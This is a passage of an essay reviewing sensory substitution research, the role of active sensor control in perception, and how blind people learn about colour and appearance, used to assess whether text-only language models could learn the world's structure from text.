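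Auvray and colleagues suggest that the cardboard works by breaking the strict link between movement and sound. A given head position always produces the same sound without the cardboard, but can produce either sound or silence with it. Something must therefore be able to come between the listener and the source, so the source must be some distance away.

That reasoning requires a lot of prior knowledge. The participants knew they were holding cardboard in front of their faces and that cardboard blocks some things. They also had a list that included the right answer. Their ratings show what they believed about the equipment, which is different from experiencing an object out in the room. Some of the improvement may also have come from extra practice, since no live group repeated the session without the cardboard.

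In both experiments, people learned from the signal alone that it depended on their movements, but not that it came from an object. Auvray and colleagues' participants had only 20 minutes before the first ratings, so they might have learned more with weeks of use.

### Learning the code

A short explanation can do as much as some hours of practice. In Kim and Zatorre (2008), *Generalized learning of visual-to-auditory substitution in sighted individuals*, 18 sighted people learned to use the vOICe in one of two ways. One group trained over two sessions, watching abstract shapes while hearing their sounds, without any explanation of the code. The other group was told the rules for converting images into sound but did not train. Everyone then listened to sounds and picked the matching picture out of five. Both groups beat the 20% expected from guessing, and their scores did not differ significantly.

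In a second experiment, ten people received neither an explanation of the rules nor feedback. They picked the right abstract figure 34% of the time, so they had worked out something about the code. With pictures of everyday objects they scored 17%, no better than guessing. Eight people who had just heard the rules but had not yet trained scored 49% with the figures and 47% with the objects. The uninformed people did use what they knew about objects, but it misled them. When they heard a high-pitched sound, they looked for an object that would make one.

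The eight informed people then trained for three weeks and became better at identifying pictures that were not used in training. They could not have memorised the sounds for those pictures, so they must have learned to apply the rules.

Even the feedback during training can be verbal. *A self-training program for sensory substitution devices* (Buchs, Haimler and colleagues, 2021) tested 50 sighted people on the EyeMusic, which represents pictures with musical notes and colours with different instruments. After a brief spoken explanation, and with no previous exposure to the device's sounds, participants identified what the sounds represented more often than chance. Four groups of ten then trained for about 75 minutes. People who received spoken or written descriptions of each picture improved and did not differ significantly from people who saw the picture, though groups this small could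 hide a moderate difference. A phrase such as "a diagonal line" can replace the picture only for someone who already knows what a diagonal line is.

The vOICe's code may also be easy to learn because people tend to associate high notes with high positions. In *Learning visual to auditory sensory substitution reveals flexibility* (2025), Kucinkas, Retsa and colleagues, including Meijer, tested this with 60 sighted adults in three groups. One group learned the usual code. Another learned a code with the axes swapped, so that pitch rose from left to right and the scan ran from top to bottom. The third learned a single, randomly assigned tone for each picture.

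After less than half an hour of training with simple black-and-white shapes, participants again matched sounds to one of five pictures. Those who used the usual code scored 34 percentage points higher than those who heard random tones, and those who used the swapped code scored 25 points higher. The 9-point gap between the two codes was not significant (p = 0.19), but the usual code could still be somewhat easier, since each group had only 20 people.

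For shapes that had not appeared in training, people with either systematic code scored above the 20% expected from guessing, while people with random tones did worse. The result for the swapped code only just reached significance (p = 0.041). Kucinkas and colleagues point out that participants may first have judged whether a sound was familiar, which would have narrowed their options and raised the score expected from guessing to 33%. The random tones were also a weak comparison, because single tones are harder to tell apart than the richer sounds of the systematic codes.

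An earlier study by Stiles and Shimojo, which Kucinkas and colleagues cite, found that the same kind of swap made the sounds significantly harder to interpret. The people in that study were new to the device, which may explain the different results, since a natural-feeling code could help people guess at first and matter less once they have practised. A code does seem to need a systematic relation between sounds and pictures. If each picture were assigned a random tone, listeners could identify only the pictures they had already encountered. This supports the idea that structure is what matters in an unusual channel, although these participants learned the structure by matching sounds to pictures they could see.

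### People who have never seen

People who have been blind from birth cannot match the signal to remembered sights. Past visual experience seems to affect what users get from a device. Briscoe quotes an early test in which White and colleagues placed two upright rods on a slowly turning turntable in front of the vibrating chair's camera. Some sighted people said the rods were moving in depth the first time they felt the display. Several blind people experienced the same thing after spending about an hour turning one turntable by hand while an object on a second, linked turntable turned in front of the camera. By then they could also say where two or three objects stood on the turntable. The comparison is informal, and Briscoe's account does not say how the blind participants did before that hour.

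Kim and Zatorre cite a more controlled comparison by Renier, Bruyer and De Volder, who used another device that turns pictures into sound. Sighted users experienced an illusion in which a vertical line looks longer than an equally long horizontal one, but people blind from early in life did not. This strengthens the suspicion that such illusions come from visual memory or imagery rather than the signal.

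People who are blind from birth and then gain sight are in the reverse situation. They know many shapes by touch and suddenly receive a new kind of signal about them. In the seventeenth century, William Molyneux asked the philosopher John Locke whether such a person could tell a cube from a sphere by looking. *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* discusses a prominent 2011 attempt by Richard Held and colleagues to find out.

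Held's team tested five patients aged 8 to 17 within two days of eye surgery. Before surgery, none of them could see shapes, and most could only tell light from dark. In each trial, the patient felt or saw a shape from a children's set, then had to pick it out from a pair. Patients were right 98% of the time when they felt both the first shape and the pair, and 92% when they saw both. When they felt the first shape and had to pick it out by sight, they were right only 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

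The researchers were able to retest three of the patients with new shapes, one after only five days. All three had improved significantly without any training beyond everyday life. Knowing a shape by touch was therefore not enough to recognise it by sight, but the patients quickly learned to connect the two senses once they could use both.

Schwenkler (2012) objects that the patients may not yet have been able to see three-dimensional shape properly. They could have matched one seen shape to another by a simpler feature, such as the number of lines, which would not have helped them recognise a shape they had only felt. In that case, their failure would be weak evidence about the link between sight and touch. Held and colleagues had considered a similar explanation and thought it unlikely, because other newly sighted patients took many months to learn to pick out objects by sight, whereas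 these patients improved within days.

Newborns can be tested before years of experience affect the result. *What do We Know about Neonatal Cognition?* describes a test in which researchers let a baby get used to an object in its hand, then show it that object and a new one. If the baby can tell by sight which one it held, the link between touch and sight exists before experience could have taught it. Some researchers have reported that newborns can do this, but Held and colleagues note that these results are hard to repeat.

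### What the visual cortex does in blind users

Brain scans can make the devices seem to restore vision. In sighted people, one part of the visual cortex responds strongly to written words and another to the shapes of bodies. The word area also responds when blind people read through a device. Striem-Amit and Amedi found in 2014 that the body area responds when people blind from birth hear sounds representing body shapes. These people had never seen a body, so visual memories cannot explain the response.

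However, a scan shows where the brain is active, not what the person experiences. Kupers, Fumal and colleagues (2006) looked for the experience more directly in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex induces somatotopically organized qualia*. Transcranial magnetic stimulation sends a brief magnetic pulse through the skull to activate or disrupt a small region of the brain. When applied over the visual cortex, at the back of the head, it normally makes people see flashes of light.

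Participants trained for a week with a device that presents pictures as patterns of tingling on the tongue. According to Briscoe's summary, three participants who had been blind from early in life and one who had gone blind later then felt tingling on the tongue when they received pulses over the visual cortex. Where they felt it depended on which part of the cortex the pulse reached. Blindfolded sighted participants saw only flashes, although they did the device task equally well. Kupers and colleagues conclude that what someone experiences when a brain region is active depends on where its input comes from. Activity in the visual cortex therefore does not by itself show that a device user is seeing.

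This effect can occur without a device. Ptito, Fumal and colleagues (2008), in *TMS of the occipital cortex induces tactile sensations in the fingers*, found that magnetic pulses over the visual cortex made some blind Braille readers feel touches on their fingers. Touch devices can also produce visual experiences. Ortiz, Poch and colleagues (2011), in *Recruitment of Occipital Cortex during Sensory Substitution Training*, trained 18 blind and 10 blindfolded sighted people for three months to identify geometric figures with a touch device. Seven of the blind participants spontaneously reported flashes of light that matched the touches, and no sighted participant did. Among the blind participants, only these seven showed activity in the visual cortex. According to Briscoe, the people who saw flashes had lost their sight later in life. If so, past vision may have shaped the experience.

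The visual cortex also contributes to non-visual tasks in blind people. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* reports that disrupting it with magnetic pulses makes people who went blind early worse at locating sounds, remembering words and identifying Braille, but does not affect sighted people. One expert Braille reader could no longer read Braille after a stroke damaged this region on both sides of the brain.

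Researchers disagree about where these abilities come from. Some think that losing a sense rewires the brain, so that touch and hearing take over the unused visual cortex. Others think the brain is organised by task from the start, so a region that identifies shapes can use input from any sense. Kupers and Ptito have suggested that both could be true, with blindness exposing connections that vision normally masks.

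The tongue experiment fits either view. Blind and sighted participants differed, as rewiring would predict, but vision could also have been masking the same connections in the sighted group. The word and body areas are better evidence that some organisation exists before any visual experience, because rewiring alone does not explain why a body-shape region is in the usual place in someone who has never seen. That region may still need years of touch and movement to develop.

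### A learner with no body or senses

No device experiment has included a learner with no prior knowledge of the world. Even a person blind from birth who has heard nothing about the device has spent a lifetime handling objects, walking through rooms and turning towards sounds, and has learned a great deal through language. The studies mostly show people connecting a new signal to a world they already know. When experimenters did not explain the device, people had trouble linking the signal to an object. Held's patients already knew about shapes, but apparently still needed some experience of using sight and touch together.

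This does not prove that a text-only model must fail. Uninformed device users had minutes of practice, whereas a model trains on an enormous amount of text. Babies also start without explanations or a familiar world, and they still learn about objects, but they have a body, several senses that respond to the same things, and a brain that evolution has shaped for the job. Their success shows that a learner can do without prior knowledge of objects, but not that it can do without those other advantages.

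The dispute about the visual cortex matters for the same reason. If rewiring explains most of what blind users can do, the brain looks like a general learner that can find structure in whatever signal it receives, which would make the comparison with a neural network more promising. If the devices work because the brain is already organised to find shapes and positions, they show what a signal can do for a brain organised that way. The evidence from people blind from birth leans towards this second explanation. Even if rewiring is the better explanation, the visual cortex still gets its new input from working senses.

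Briscoe's account of distal attribution as unconscious inference also suggests that much depends on what users already have, because the inference relies on assumptions about what the world is usually like, which can be innate or learned. A text-only model would have to learn all such assumptions from text. The device studies don't rule that out, but they give little reason to expect it, because their participants already had these assumptions. Uninformed users did reliably discover for themselves that the signal changed when they moved, but a model that only reads text cannot make that discovery.

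## Does the user have to control the sensor?

A text-only model has no influence over what it reads in training, because its predictions don't change which text comes next. If device users perceive objects only when they control the sensor themselves, the argument from sensory substitution to such models fails at step 4, which says that the receiver does not need control.

Whether the user has to control the sensor is hard to test, because when a person takes hold of a camera, the signal starts to change, the person can feel where the camera is pointing, and the person decides where to point it next. Only the last of these is control, and comparing a moving camera with a fixed one doesn't separate its effect from the effects of the other two.

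### The case for control

White and colleagues used the vibrating chair to compare a fixed camera with one that people turned themselves. People described feelings on their backs when the camera was fixed, but objects in front of them when they controlled it. With a fixed camera and no correction, they were still close to guessing after 60 trials of telling a circle, a square and a triangle apart. When they were corrected and could sweep the camera across the shapes, they got everything right in their third block of 18 trials and answered within about a second.

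Correction explains part of that improvement. People who received correction, apparently without moving the camera, reached 60% accuracy after 54 trials, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Experienced users could also do some tasks with hardly any movement. Six blind people with at least 15 hours of practice took 1.2 seconds on average to judge whether stripes were vertical or horizontal, and they and a sighted comparison group made only one mistake in 480 trials. Judging depth, by saying which edge of a checkerboard tilted away, was harder. All the blind users swept the camera back and forth, took 8.4 seconds on average and were right 83% of the time.

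Even perceiving depth did not always require the user's own movement. Some people felt the rods moving in depth as they turned on a turntable, and some ducked when a sudden turn of the zoom lever enlarged the image on their backs. Neither change came from the user aiming the camera, although these people may well have aimed it at other times.

White and colleagues suggested that distal attribution occurs if, and only if, the signal changes with the user's own movements. The results from uninformed participants in Epstein's and Auvray's experiments are evidence against the claim that such control is sufficient, but leave open whether it is necessary.

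Gapenne (2014), in *The co-constitution of the self and the world*, argues that the user does have to control the sensor. If the vibration on a user's back moves to the left, either the object has moved left or the camera has turned right, and the user has to be able to tell these apart. Gapenne thinks proprioception, the sense of the position and movement of one's own body, makes this possible. Light and sound can change because of events elsewhere, but signals from receptors in the muscles, tendons and joints are tied to what the body is doing. They can therefore serve as a fixed reference for working out which other changes come from the user's own movement.

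A more ambitious case comes from the sensorimotor contingency theory, which Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë set out in 2001. According to this theory, perceiving is something a person does, using practical knowledge of how sensations change with movement. Briscoe gives the example that squeezing a sponge produces a different pattern of sensations in the hand than squeezing a lump of dry clay. In vision, an object's image grows as the viewer approaches and shifts left as the eyes turn right.

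A patch of vibration on the chair grows and shifts just as the camera's picture does, so the vibrations follow the regularities of vision. Susan Hurley and Noë therefore think users learn to perceive through the chair by mastering the change from the regularities of touch to those of vision, and that they can master it only by moving actively. If they are right, better information would not fully make up for a passive person's lack of movement, because skilled movement is part of perceiving itself.

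### Animals that saw but could not steer

The best-known evidence for this view is an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein ran in the early 1960s. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in a lit carousel in pairs, for three hours a day over eight weeks (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020, *Rediscovering Richard Held*). One kitten walked, and its movements pulled along the other, which could not walk but saw much the same things. This is a yoked experiment, in which a passive participant receives the same movements and stimulation that an active partner produces.

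Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a platform with a shallow drop on one side and what looks like a deep one on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, while the passive ones gave no sign of doing so.

To test whether the passive kittens were just reluctant to respond to anything they saw, Held's team gave each kitten both kinds of experience, with one eye open while it walked and the other open while the apparatus carried it. The kittens avoided the drop when using the first eye but not when using the second.

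The philosopher Jesse Prinz has objected that the passive kittens may have seen the drop clearly and only lacked practice in connecting what they saw with how to move their legs. Behaviour alone cannot settle this, so evidence from the brain is useful.

*Visuomotor Coupling Shapes a Sensorimotor Circuit in Mouse Cortex* (Attinger, 2018) reports a similar experiment on mice, which Attinger and colleagues first published in *Cell* in 2017. The mice lived in the dark except for six two-hour sessions. In each session, a mouse stood on a ball that it could turn by running. Its head was held still, and a screen around it showed a virtual corridor. The mice trained in pairs. When one mouse ran, the corridor moved on both screens. The other, yoked mouse could also run, but its running didn't affect what it saw.

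Attinger then let both groups of mice control their own corridors and occasionally froze the picture for a second while they ran, so that what they saw no longer matched their running. In the mice that had controlled the picture in training, about 40% of the recorded neurons in one layer of the visual cortex responded to this mismatch, compared with 26% in the yoked mice. In the first group, freezing a replayed picture while the mouse stood still produced almost no overall response, so the neurons were reacting to the conflict between running and seeing. In the yoked mice, both kinds of freeze produced about the same response, which suggests that most of these neurons were reacting to the picture stopping.

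Attinger explains this as a subtraction. A neuron receives an excitatory signal that grows with running speed and an inhibitory signal that grows with the speed of the picture. When the picture moves as the running predicts, the signals cancel. If the picture stops while the mouse is still running, the inhibition drops and the neuron fires. The yoked mice had both signals but lacked the experience needed to balance them. Widmer (2022), a later paper from the same laboratory, describes mismatch responses as absent in mice raised without this coupling between running and the picture. That description is fair if "mismatch responses" means responses to the conflict itself.

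The damage was temporary, and the two groups' responses became alike over eight days with normal light and some control of the picture. Separate groups of coupled and yoked mice both learned to steer through a virtual space within six one-hour sessions.

These experiments are good evidence that a developing brain needs its movements to have regular visual consequences. They are weaker evidence that it needs control, because the yoked mice lost both. The mice ran when they liked while the corridor moved at another mouse's pace, so their running didn't predict what they would see. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, point out that many human studies have the same flaw. People do better with a device when the signal depends on their own movements, but the comparison group usually gets a signal unrelated to their movements, as did Auvray's participants who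 heard recordings.

### Keeping the information and removing the control

In 1988, Walk, Shepherd and Miller wondered whether the carried kittens had failed because they were bored. They raised kittens in similar conditions but gave them something worth looking at. Some kittens stayed in one place and watched toy cars race round a track. Others rode in a go-cart that they could start by lifting their heads to close a switch. Neither group walked, but both could later tell the deep side of the visual cliff from the shallow side. Kittens that had similar amounts of light but nothing to hold their attention could not.

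This is a serious problem for the claim that animals must walk to learn to see depth. It also offers another explanation of the experiment with one eye open at a time, since a kitten may pay less attention when something is carrying it. However, the kittens still had some control over what they saw without walking. The go-cart riders decided when to move, and even those watching the cars could change their view by moving their heads and eyes.

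People can stay passive when asked and describe what they experience, which let Froese and Ortiz-Garin test two possible roles for a person's control over movement. If control is only instrumental, it matters because it produces useful information, so a passive person who receives the same information should do just as well. If control is constitutive, it is part of perceiving, so removing it should change the perception in some way even when the information stays the same.

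The Enactive Torch measures the distance to whatever is in front of it and turns this into vibration in the hand. Two people sat on opposite sides of a box, each holding a torch. Both torches were attached to one sliding bar, so when the active person moved, the passive person's hand moved too and both torches produced the same vibration. The participants wore opaque goggles and headphones and did not know the torches were connected. Two objects, 5 cm and 8 cm wide, were placed above the torches. After a five-second sweep, each person pressed a button to say which was wider.

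Thirty-five pairs did 60 trials each. The active participants were right 70.8% of the time and the passive ones 72.1%, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.46). The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of control from about 5 percentage points worse to 2 points better, so control made little or no difference to scores on this task.

The task may not have tested perception. Wider objects made the torch vibrate for longer, and several participants said they had counted during each vibration and then compared the counts. The passive participants may have had an advantage, because they could concentrate on counting while their partners also had to move the torch at a steady speed. The active participants also had little to control, since they could only slide the torch sideways. Froese and Ortiz-Garin conclude that the result fits an instrumental role better,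 but that future experiments need to establish whether people are perceiving anything.

In *Uncovering the Role of Intention in Active and Passive Perception* (2023), Sangati, Lobo and colleagues gave people more freedom. Each active participant held a robot arm with a newer version of the torch attached and moved it up, down and sideways to explore a rectangle hidden behind a curtain. The torch vibrated whenever it pointed at the rectangle. The robot recorded the movement and later replayed it while a passive partner's arm rested on the robot arm. After ten seconds of exploration, participants drew a line on a touch screen to show how wide or tall the rectangle was.

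The other difference was whether participants knew in advance which dimension to report. In some trials the experimenters told them to perceive the width, or the height. In the rest they said only "Explore the object", and participants found out the dimension afterwards.

Twenty-six people completed 72 trials each. Sangati and colleagues measured how closely the estimates correlated with the true sizes, and how consistent each person was about the same size. They did not score raw error because nobody had told participants how far away the rectangles were, and a small near rectangle gives the same signal as a larger one further off. Knowing the task improved both measures (p < 0.01 and p < 0.05). Control had no significant effect on either, and knowing the task did not help one group significantly more than the other.

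Passive participants who knew they would report the width may have benefited from paying attention to it, from better movements, or from both. Active participants moved differently when they knew they would report the width. They mostly swept from side to side, and the robot replayed these sweeps to passive partners who had received the same instruction.

The missing effect of control is weaker evidence that control doesn't matter than it looks, because each group had only 13 people and pairs varied a lot. In two pairs the passive person was significantly less consistent than the active one, while in some others the passive person was more consistent. Sangati and colleagues measured activity in the upper arm to check that passive participants were not secretly helping the robot, and found much less of it than in the active group. But passive participants with more muscle activity tended to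 give estimates that followed the true sizes more closely (a correlation of 0.53, p = 0.067). Because this correlation is not significant, Sangati and colleagues rule out secret movement as an explanation. That seems too quick, since a real effect could easily miss significance with 13 people.

A recent result does favour control. Echolocators click their tongues and use the echoes to find objects around them. *The role of motor control in echolocation performance* (2025) tested one proficient echolocator with artificial clicks and echoes that seemed to come from an object 1 metre away, slightly to the left or right. The echolocator answered correctly 95% of the time when pressing a key to trigger the clicks, and 85% of the time when the clicks came automatically. With two to five clicks, the smallest angle the echolocator could reliably judge was 1.5 degrees with the key and 7 degrees with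 automatic clicks.

The differences are large, but the conditions were not matched. In the first, the echolocator chose the timing and number of clicks, while in the second, the clicks came in fixed, evenly spaced sequences. A person who can ask for another click when unsure and stop when sure will collect better evidence than someone given a set number. The result therefore shows that choosing one's own samples helps. An experimenter could test whether triggering the clicks adds anything further by recording the echolocator's own sequences and playing them back on another day. Showing that the effect is general would also require more than one participant.

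### What movement tells the perceiver

If passive users can match active ones when they receive the same information, perhaps movement helps because it provides information. Briscoe develops this idea into an alternative to the sensorimotor contingency theory, in which distal attribution is an unconscious inference and movement serves two functions.

One function of controlling the sensor is to give the user evidence against the usual explanation of touch, that something is pressing on the skin. Turning a camera on a tripod should not change what is pressing on the skin, so if the vibration changes every time the camera turns, the cause is probably something else.

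The user also has to keep track of the camera. The pattern on the skin contains clues about how objects are arranged in front of the lens. For example, an object higher up in the picture of a table is usually further back. But a user who knows that an object is half a metre to the left of the lens can't locate it relative to their own body without also knowing where the camera is and which way it points. People who aim the camera get this information from proprioception and from the brain's record of the commands it sends to the muscles. Briscoe adds that a passive user could in principle get it some other way.

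Triangulation shows how much depends on this. Suppose someone has a light sensor on one finger, like the participants in Siegle and Warren's distance experiment. The sensor responds to a lamp when the finger points 14 degrees inward from straight ahead. Half a metre to the right, it responds again when the finger points 14 degrees inward from the other side. The two lines of sight meet at the lamp, directly in front of the midpoint between the two positions. Its distance d is

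d = (0.5 m / 2) / tan 14° ≈ 0.25 m / 0.25 = 1 m

Without the distance between the two positions, the angles give only the shape of the triangle. They show that the lamp is twice as far away as the positions are from each other, which could mean 10 cm away for positions 5 cm apart or 10 metres for positions 5 metres apart. Someone who thinks the hand moved 40 cm when it moved 50 cm will place the lamp at 80 cm instead of 100 cm.

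The formula doesn't depend on who moved the hand. If a robot carried it from one position to the other, the same angles and spacing would give the same distance. The person needs to feel how far the hand went and which way the finger pointed. Gapenne similarly describes exploration as a series of states that each combine a position (x, y, z) with a sensation of 1 or 0, but he thinks the user has to produce the movement. A robot moving someone's hand along the same path would produce the same series, so if the user does need control, the reason must be something the series leaves out.

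Briscoe's point about the most probable cause can also be put into numbers, here invented for illustration. Suppose that at first the brain gives odds of 1 to 99 that the vibration has a distant cause. The camera then turns right and the pattern shifts left. It moves forward and the pattern grows. It turns away and the vibration stops. If each of these is ten times as likely with a distant cause as without one, and each is independent evidence, Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by ten each time:

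1/99 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1000/99 ≈ 10

The odds are now about 10 to 1 in favour of a distant cause, a probability of 91%. The calculation is the same whether the user or an assistant moved the camera, provided the user can tell how it moved. If the user doesn't know the camera is moving, a distant cause may be no more likely to produce a shifting pattern than something sliding across the skin is. If so, each factor is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 99.

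A passive user might fall between these cases and feel the movements only vaguely. If each observation favours a distant cause by a factor of 3, the odds after three observations are 27 to 99, or a probability of about 21%. Control can therefore make a large practical difference even if it provides only clearer information. This also helps explain why Auvray's uninformed participants did not settle on an outside object as the cause until they had the cardboard. Before then, moving about did little to favour one explanation over another.

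### Evidence from prisms

Briscoe's best support comes from experiments that used no substitution device. Prisms in front of the eyes can shift the view to one side, so people miss when they reach for things. With practice they correct for the shift, and when the prisms come off they miss in the opposite direction for a while.

Held and his colleagues studied this in people before they studied kittens. In one experiment, people looked through a prism at their hand while either they or an experimenter moved it. Only those who moved it themselves adapted to the prism. In a later experiment, people who walked around wearing prisms adapted, but people pushed in a wheelchair did not. Held concluded that adaptation depends on feedback from one's own movements.

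Other researchers had trouble repeating these results. Several studies in the 1960s found that people could adapt when someone else moved their limb or whole body, and Kravitz and Wallach (1966) found adaptation in people who did not move at all. According to Briscoe, all of these people experienced a clear conflict between where they saw the limb and where they felt it. People feel a limb's position more accurately when they move it themselves, which makes the conflict easier to notice. This would explain why control usually helps and why people can sometimes adapt without it. Irvin Rock concluded in 1966 that movement matters because it lets people register certain information, "not because movement per se is necessary".

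Some of Held's findings are harder to explain away. His team had people wear prisms that made straight lines look curved or tilted, in surroundings that contained only random spots, so nothing they saw could show them what a straight line should look like. People who walked around adapted, while those who travelled the same route in a wheelchair or cart adapted much less. Briscoe could plausibly reply, though only after the fact, that when people see only spots, the main information left is the feeling of their own movement, and that passengers get a poorer version of it.

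Another wheelchair experiment is a problem for both sides. The participants drove the wheelchair themselves, so they controlled where they went and saw the results, but they still did not adapt as walkers did. Held's team inferred that the feedback has to come from the skill that is adapting, in this case walking. Bermejo and colleagues, who favour an action-based view, predict that the drivers would have adapted eventually, and that people used to wheelchairs would have done so sooner. Until someone tests this, the result suggests that control over one's movement in general is not enough.

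The most direct challenge to Briscoe comes from Mark Wexler's experiments with moving dots that people can see as more than one arrangement in depth. The dots moved the same way each time, but what people saw depended on whether they moved their own heads, were moved by an experimenter, or wheeled themselves in a wheelchair by hand. Wexler concluded that neither the display nor proprioception could explain the difference, and that the details of the command to the muscles mattered.

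Briscoe can accept this, because he already counts the brain's record of its own commands as information. But this makes his view harder to tell apart from its rival, because a passive person has no such record, and so no experiment can give active and passive people exactly the same information. The two views then disagree about whether other sources can replace what the record provides. Apparently they can when someone judges the width of an object with a torch, though it seems they sometimes cannot when someone has to see depth in an ambiguous display.

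### Using a skill and learning it

Nearly all the human experiments with matched movements tested people who had just begun to use a device or had already learned to control it. Froese and Ortiz-Garin gave each participant two practice trials and no feedback afterwards, so participants had little chance to learn to perceive through the torch. Sangati and colleagues had everyone practise actively first, including those who would later be passive, and the echolocator was already an expert.

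Some versions of the sensorimotor contingency theory require movement only during learning. On these versions, people who have the skill can use it while keeping still because they know how the signal would change if they moved. Passive participants who had already practised with the robot should therefore do fairly well, and so should White and colleagues' experienced users when they judged stripes with hardly any camera movement. The yoked experiments count against the idea that perceivers must always control the sensor, but not against the idea that they must have controlled it at some point.

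Only the animal experiments tested first learning, and none of them isolated the effect of control. The yoked mice had feedback that contradicted their running, the kittens in the carousel may not have been paying attention, and the kittens watching toy cars could still move their heads. In a better test, people who had never used a device would train for many hours while someone else moved the sensor, and they would always be able to feel where it was. The experimenters would score their answers and also ask them where the source of the signal seemed to be. Briscoe's account predicts that these people would come to experience objects at a distance, while Hurley and Noë's predicts that they would not.

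Bermejo and colleagues add that "active" and "passive" are matters of degree. A person can start a movement, control its course or just monitor it. The passive participants on the robot arm neither started the movement nor controlled its course, but they knew what it was for and could follow it closely. An experiment with adults can remove their control over the new device, but not the effects of years of moving their own eyes and hands.

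Step 4 is therefore more defensible than the early work with the vibrating chair suggested, but only in a limited form. People can use a signal that someone else controls if they know how the sensor moved and have learned from their own movements what the resulting changes in the signal mean. A text-only model has no movements of its own to learn from. If Briscoe is right, text could make up for some of this by describing how a change of position changes what someone perceives, as in "when I walked round the barn, the river came into view". Researchers have studied people who lack a sense to find out whether such descriptions can substitute for experience.

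## How far can language replace a missing sense in people?

Colour has no equivalent in touch or hearing, so most of what people blind from birth know about it must come from what sighted people say. This makes them the closest human case to a text-only model. Their knowledge of colour can help test step 3 of the argument, that human-written text carries enough of the world's structure.

John Locke, to whom Molyneux put the question about cubes and spheres, thought that no amount of explanation could make a blind person understand colour (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019, *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*). Someone who learned that marigolds are yellow might suppose that "yellow" described their texture.

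Children seem to do better than that. In 1985 the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described Kelli, a blind four-year-old who held out her hands when someone told her to look. When they asked her to make sure her mother couldn't see an object, she put it in her pocket. She used "look" for examining things with her hands, but she knew that her mother looked in a different way and that only eyes can detect colour.

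### Verbs of seeing

In *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) examined such knowledge in more detail than a few well-chosen words from one child allow. They asked 25 adults blind from birth and 22 sighted adults to rate 2,041 pairs of verbs for similarity in meaning, from 1 to 7, which took each person six to eight hours. They then compared both groups with 266 sighted people who had rated some of the pairs online.

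Blind people's ratings of verbs about sight and light were about as close to those of a sighted online group as other sighted people's were. For verbs of seeing, such as "peek" and "stare", average ratings correlated with the online group's at 0.81 for the blind group and 0.84 for the sighted group. For verbs of giving off light, such as "glow" and "twinkle", the correlations were 0.93 and 0.91. Both groups distinguished brief looks from long ones, steady lights from flickering ones and bright lights from dim ones.

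Ratings like these might reflect only which words tend to occur together in other people's speech. Bedny and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because similarity ratings predict how people do on other tasks, such as deciding whether a robin is a bird. But a learner who knew only the patterns of words might do well on those tasks too. Their better reasons are that blind people use visual words sensibly in conversation, and that they use the same brain regions as sighted people when they draw conclusions from sentences about seeing. Still, similarity ratings measure relations among words, which are what a text-only model's vectors capture. The study is good evidence that language conveys those relations in detail, but weaker evidence about what else a speaker needs in order to know what sparkling is.

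### What animals look like

Kim and colleagues had 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults sort cards with the names of 30 animals into piles, first by one aspect of appearance and then by another. The blind participants' cards were in Braille. The researchers also measured how easy each aspect is to put into words, using an index that is higher when sighted people describe their piles with fewer words and agree more on which words to use.

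| Aspect | Correlation between blind and sighted groups' sorting | Ease of putting into words |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted people agreed least about colour, even though it is the easiest part of appearance to describe. When sorting animals by colour, sighted people made piles of white animals, pink animals and so on, but the blind group's sorting showed no such piles. This suggests that blind people don't learn about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions.

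Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has feathers and wings. This works well for shape and texture but fails for colour, because polar bears, swans and sheep are all white and have little else in common.

The blind participants' mistakes support the idea that they inferred an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Half of them said that hippos have fur, and 30% said that elephants do, as one would guess from knowing that they are mammals. Almost all the sighted participants said that both have bare skin. Blind participants hardly ever said that a bird has fur. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of blind participants chose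 the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference was occasionally more accurate than sight. Blind participants were more likely than sighted participants to say that sharks have scales (55% against 20%), which is correct, though the scales are too fine to see easily.

Even where inference worked, blind participants were less consistent about fine distinctions. Blind and sighted participants both ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only sighted participants consistently ranked bears above cows. Agreement with the size rankings of an online sighted sample averaged 81% for the sighted group and 50% for the blind group.

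The colour result is weaker evidence against learning from remembered descriptions than it first appears. The index measures how easily people can name a colour when asked, not how often they mention it. People rarely say that a swan is white. Kim and colleagues considered whether people talk less about animals' colours than about their shapes, but knew of no evidence that they do. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis replied in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors* (2019) that the information may be missing from what blind people hear. If so, blind people could remember descriptions well and still not know the colour of a swan. The hippos and giraffes are better evidence for inference, because few people can have told the blind participants that hippos are furry.

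Locke would have explained this differently. He thought that a blind person who had felt shapes before could learn a statue's shape from a description, but not its colour. Kim and colleagues admit that their results do not fully rule out his view.

### Knowing a colour and knowing how colour works

A 2021 study by Judy Kim, Bedny and others separated facts about particular colours from an understanding of what colour depends on. Trott describes it in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*. The researchers asked blind and sighted adults to name a common colour for each object in a set, then asked how likely two objects of the same type were to share a colour.

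Blind people agreed less than sighted people about the particular colours. The groups did not differ on how likely two things of the same kind are to share a colour. Both said that two bananas or two fire engines are more likely to be the same colour than two pairs of trousers. They also gave similar reasons, citing growth or evolution for natural things and people's needs and tastes for manufactured ones.

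Some blind participants said that polar bears are black so that they can absorb heat in the cold. The reasoning is sound, although the answer is wrong about the fur (a polar bear's skin is black). *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (Indiana Public Media, 2022) describes another part of the study, in which participants imagined an explorer finding unfamiliar objects on a remote island. Participants could not have remembered descriptions of these objects, but blind people's inferences from the type of object closely resembled sighted people's, according to Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society.

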